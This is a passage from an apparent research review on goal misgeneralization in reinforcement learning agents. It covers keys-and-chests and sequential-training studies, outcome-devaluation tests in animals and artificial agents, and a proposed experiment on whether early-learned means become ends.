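More varied training can prevent these mistakes. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the CoinRun experiment with coins scattered over the last fifth of each training level. The agent then learned to collect coins wherever they were in the level.

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, rebuilt the keys-and-chests task to find what share of training mazes must distinguish the two goals. Most of their mazes had 3 keys and 10 chests, and the rest had 10 keys and 3 chests. With standard training, agents kept putting too much effort into collecting keys until about 10 per cent of the mazes had more keys than chests. In a simpler task, where a mouse had to look for cheese rather than the dish it usually lay on, 1 per cent was enough.

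Rare evidence may have little effect because ignoring it barely lowers an agent's average reward. If every maze offers the same reward and one in 1,000 has surplus keys, an agent that earns nothing in those mazes loses at most 0.1 per cent of the reward it could have earned. Training may stop before it has removed such a small loss.

The researchers also tried choosing mazes in which the agent fell furthest short of the best possible score. When given the best score for each maze, the most flexible version of this method prevented the mistake even if only one in 100,000 of the original mazes had surplus keys. When the best score was estimated from earlier attempts, the method did worse on keys and chests than standard training. A high score is hard to reach by chance when there are few chests, so the estimate was often too low to show that the agent could have done better.

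These studies mixed both kinds of maze throughout training, so they show how much contrary evidence an agent needs, but not whether it matters which kind comes first.

### Goals from an earlier stage of training

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, did vary the order. They trained agents to reach a coloured shape in a maze, such as a blue diamond, for 3 million steps. They then trained copies of each agent for another 3 million steps on a second object, such as a red cross. An agent gained 1 point for reaching the object and lost 0.1 for every other step. Afterwards they put each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which it reached first, with 100 attempts at each of 276 pairs.

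An agent trained on blue diamonds and then on red crosses still went for blue objects and diamonds. The same pattern held across the 96 agents trained in two stages, even when the second goal shared neither colour nor shape with the first. This is good evidence that an agent can keep a goal through later training that leaves it out.

To explain these preferences, Brown and Young fitted a model in which an object's value is the sum of the values of its colour and shape. Training on an object raises its value towards a fixed target. It also changes the values of other objects, by an amount that depends on how similar the network finds them:

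change in another object's value = change in the trained object's value × (similarity of the two objects ÷ similarity of the trained object to itself).

The fitted similarity between a blue diamond and a red cross is slightly below zero, so training an agent on one hardly changes how much it values the other. Based on the fitted numbers, an agent trained on blue diamonds has an 81 per cent chance of going to the blue diamond in a maze that contains nothing else. After a second stage of training on red crosses, the chance is still 76 per cent, compared with 14 per cent for an agent trained only on red crosses.

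The order of the two stages mattered mainly when the goals had something in common. After training on red diamonds, an agent already tends to go to red crosses because they are red, so it makes few mistakes in the second stage and learns little about the value of crosses. As a result, the shape from the first stage has more influence than the shape from the second, whichever shape comes first.

The agents' preferences clearly depended on what they had learned in the first stage, but the order of the stages had only a small effect overall. The full model correctly predicted which of two objects an agent would prefer in 87.7 per cent of the clear cases. A version that ignored the order of the stages was correct in 87.1 per cent, and one that used only the last stage was correct in 77.3 per cent.

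Brown and Young trained each agent from only one random start, so they could not measure how much chance affects a single agent. They also rewarded every goal directly, so the agents never learned to value an object as a means to something else. The researchers did not test how long an old goal would last once pursuing it reduced the agent's reward.

### Outcome devaluation in animals and people

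Psychologists have long tested whether animals keep working for a reward that has lost its value. In a typical experiment, a rat learns to press a lever for food. The experimenters then make the food worthless to the rat, either by letting it eat its fill or by pairing the food with poison. Finally, they give the rat the lever again but withhold the food, so that it has to rely on what it already knows instead of learning from new outcomes.

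Once the rat no longer wants the food, it should press the lever less if it was pressing to get the food, but carry on if it was pressing out of habit, because nothing bad has ever followed from pressing. *Predictive representations* (2024), a review, reports that rats tended to press less after moderate training or in complex tasks, and to keep pressing after extensive training. Damage to the prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain, also made them keep pressing. Researchers often interpret the drop in pressing as model-based learning and the continued pressing as model-free learning with a cached value.

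Extensive training does not always produce a habit. In *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats*, rats learned to press a lever for alcohol. Even after at least 100 training sessions, they pressed less when they had drunk alcohol just before the test than when they had drunk sugar solution. Some rats became more sensitive to alcohol's loss of value over time, and others became less sensitive.

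The evidence from people is weaker. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) reports five failed attempts to produce habits in the laboratory by giving people more practice. Some apparent habits may also be measurement errors. *The evaluation of devaluation* (Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2026) argues that if an experiment does not make the outcome worthless enough, people may keep working for it because they still want it.

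Researchers also disagree about what a habit is. *Generative Embodied Multiple Behavior Control Systems for Human-like Agents* (2026) notes that some attribute habits to repetition rather than to cached value. On that view, someone may keep doing a thing because they have done it often, even if it never was especially rewarding. A devaluation test does not distinguish between these explanations, since it shows only that the person no longer responds to the outcome's current value.

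The test also cannot show whether a rat values pressing the lever as an end, because a rat that enjoyed pressing it would keep going, just like one acting from habit. These experiments vary the amount of training, so they provide no evidence that habits formed early in life last longer than later ones.

### Devaluation tests on artificial agents

*The LoCA Regret* (2020) adapted the idea for artificial agents. Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*, then simplified the test:

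1. The agent trains in a world with two exits. The first pays 4 and the second pays 2, so from almost anywhere it learns to head for the first.
2. The payment at the first exit falls to 1. The agent now trains only in a small area around that exit, which it can leave only by taking the exit.
3. The researchers start the agent from places all over the world. If it has worked out the consequences of the change, it heads for the second exit.

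Wan and colleagues tested three model-based agents in a simple grid world. All three did equally well before the reward at one exit fell, but only one then switched to the second exit. That agent had kept updating the stored values of places chosen at random from the whole grid. Another agent updated only the value of the place where it stood, so although it had learned about the lower reward, its stored values for distant places did not reflect it.

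The second agent therefore had an up-to-date belief but outdated cached values. In the first of the three tests for the key, it could look the same as an agent that pursues keys for their own sake.

Once training resumed across the whole grid, all three agents learned the best route. They kept their old values only while they had no new experience of the places where those values applied.

Wan and colleagues also tested two well-known systems that learn from images, PlaNet and DreamerV2, on a task in which a jointed arm had to reach one of two targets. Both adapted poorly, and an earlier study found the same for MuZero. All three systems date from 2022 or before, so newer ones may do better. *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes* (2023), for example, addresses the problem by changing which past experiences an agent keeps in memory.

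### Do the human findings apply to agents?

Cached values are the best reason to expect a similar effect in people and agents. Barberis and Jin's simulated investors kept old values for allocations they rarely held, and Wan and colleagues' agents kept old values for places they had stopped visiting. Neither corrected these values because they had no new experience of those allocations or places.

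Untried alternatives can have a similar effect. An agent that overrates keys keeps collecting them, so it should soon discover its mistake, unless keys still appear to work after they have become unnecessary.

Suppose all the chests are now unlocked. Fetching a key costs 0.1 and opening a chest earns 1, so fetching a key first still earns 0.9, as the agent expects. Opening a chest directly would earn 1, but the agent learned long ago that this earns nothing. It will fetch keys forever unless it sometimes tries opening a chest directly. If it does so on 5 per cent of chests, with a learning rate of 0.1, it needs 22 attempts, or about 440 chests, to learn that the direct way is better.

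A falling learning rate would also slow correction, as it does in people. Wan and colleagues mention that some training methods reduce learning rates and exploration over time, and may then fail to adapt to any change in reward.

The first argument against applying the human findings to learned agents is that the best-known estimates give more weight to recent years than to earlier ones, so they are no reason to expect an agent's earliest lessons to dominate.

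Developers can also put an agent back into an old situation as often as they like, make the key useless there, and raise the learning rate again, none of which anyone can do for an investor. This is a good argument if they know which values to check. If they don't, they may leave out the situations that would expose the problem, or include too few. The keys-and-chests results suggest that a small share of such situations may not be enough.

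The economic models also keep the final goal fixed. The human evidence therefore makes it more plausible that agents hold outdated beliefs and cached values, but it barely supports the idea that a means becomes an end.

### An experiment that would decide

To test whether early learning has a special effect, researchers would need to vary the period when a means was useful and keep everything else the same. Brown and Young's study comes closest to this, but it used goals that earned rewards directly, and it never made those goals useless. The design below is a proposal.

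Training would consist of three blocks of equal length. In the key block, keys open chests and only chests earn rewards. In the other two blocks, the agent learns unrelated tasks in mazes without keys or chests. Identical copies of one untrained agent go through the blocks in different orders:

| Group | First block | Second block | Third block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | Keys | Other tasks | Other tasks |
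| Middle | Other tasks | Keys | Other tasks |
| Late | Other tasks | Other tasks | Keys |

The learning rate stays the same throughout. All the agents then move to mazes in which keys open nothing and carry a penalty of 0.1 each, and the researchers count how many keys each agent collects before it starts skipping most of them. The late group should collect the most if recent training has more influence, and the early group should if early training does. If neither has more influence, the groups should collect about the same number.

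The early group will also have gone longest without seeing a key. Economists face the same difficulty with people who lived through a crash when young. But researchers can save a copy of an agent at any point, so they can compare the early group after its second block with the middle group after its third. Both will have gone one block without keys, though they differ in how much training they had before the key block.

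Some groups might learn to use keys better than others, so the researchers should measure each group's skill with keys at the end of the key block. They should also repeat the experiment from many random starts, and teach every agent a new, unrelated task during the final stage to check for plasticity loss.

Schulz and Scheuber (2026), in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, also recommend a control in which an identical copy has the same history except for the feature being tested. Here the copy would pick up the same keys and receive the same rewards at the same times, but chests would open whether or not it had a key. If this copy collected useless keys for just as long, the cause could not be that keys had once been a means to open chests. For studies of learning, they add that copies should share any running statistics and stored experience from the training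 procedure, since these can also affect later learning.

Language models need another check, because they have read many descriptions of people clinging to old habits and might be imitating them. Schulz and Scheuber suggest giving an untrained copy of the model a description of the training history. If that copy also chases useless keys, the trained model's behavior is no different from what a description alone would produce. They examined 43 studies that applied psychiatric terms to machines or produced similar states in them, and found that none had ruled out this kind of imitation.

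A second version of the experiment could lower the learning rate with each block. If the early group held on to keys longer only in that version, the likely cause would be the training schedule, which developers could change.

The researchers could tell from the number of keys collected how long the old value lasted, but not why it lasted. To find out why, they would have to freeze learning before the final stage and use the first two tests to distinguish between the interpretations. If the agents correctly predicted that keys would open nothing and still worked out new ways to get them, that would be a reason to think they had come to value keys for their own sake.
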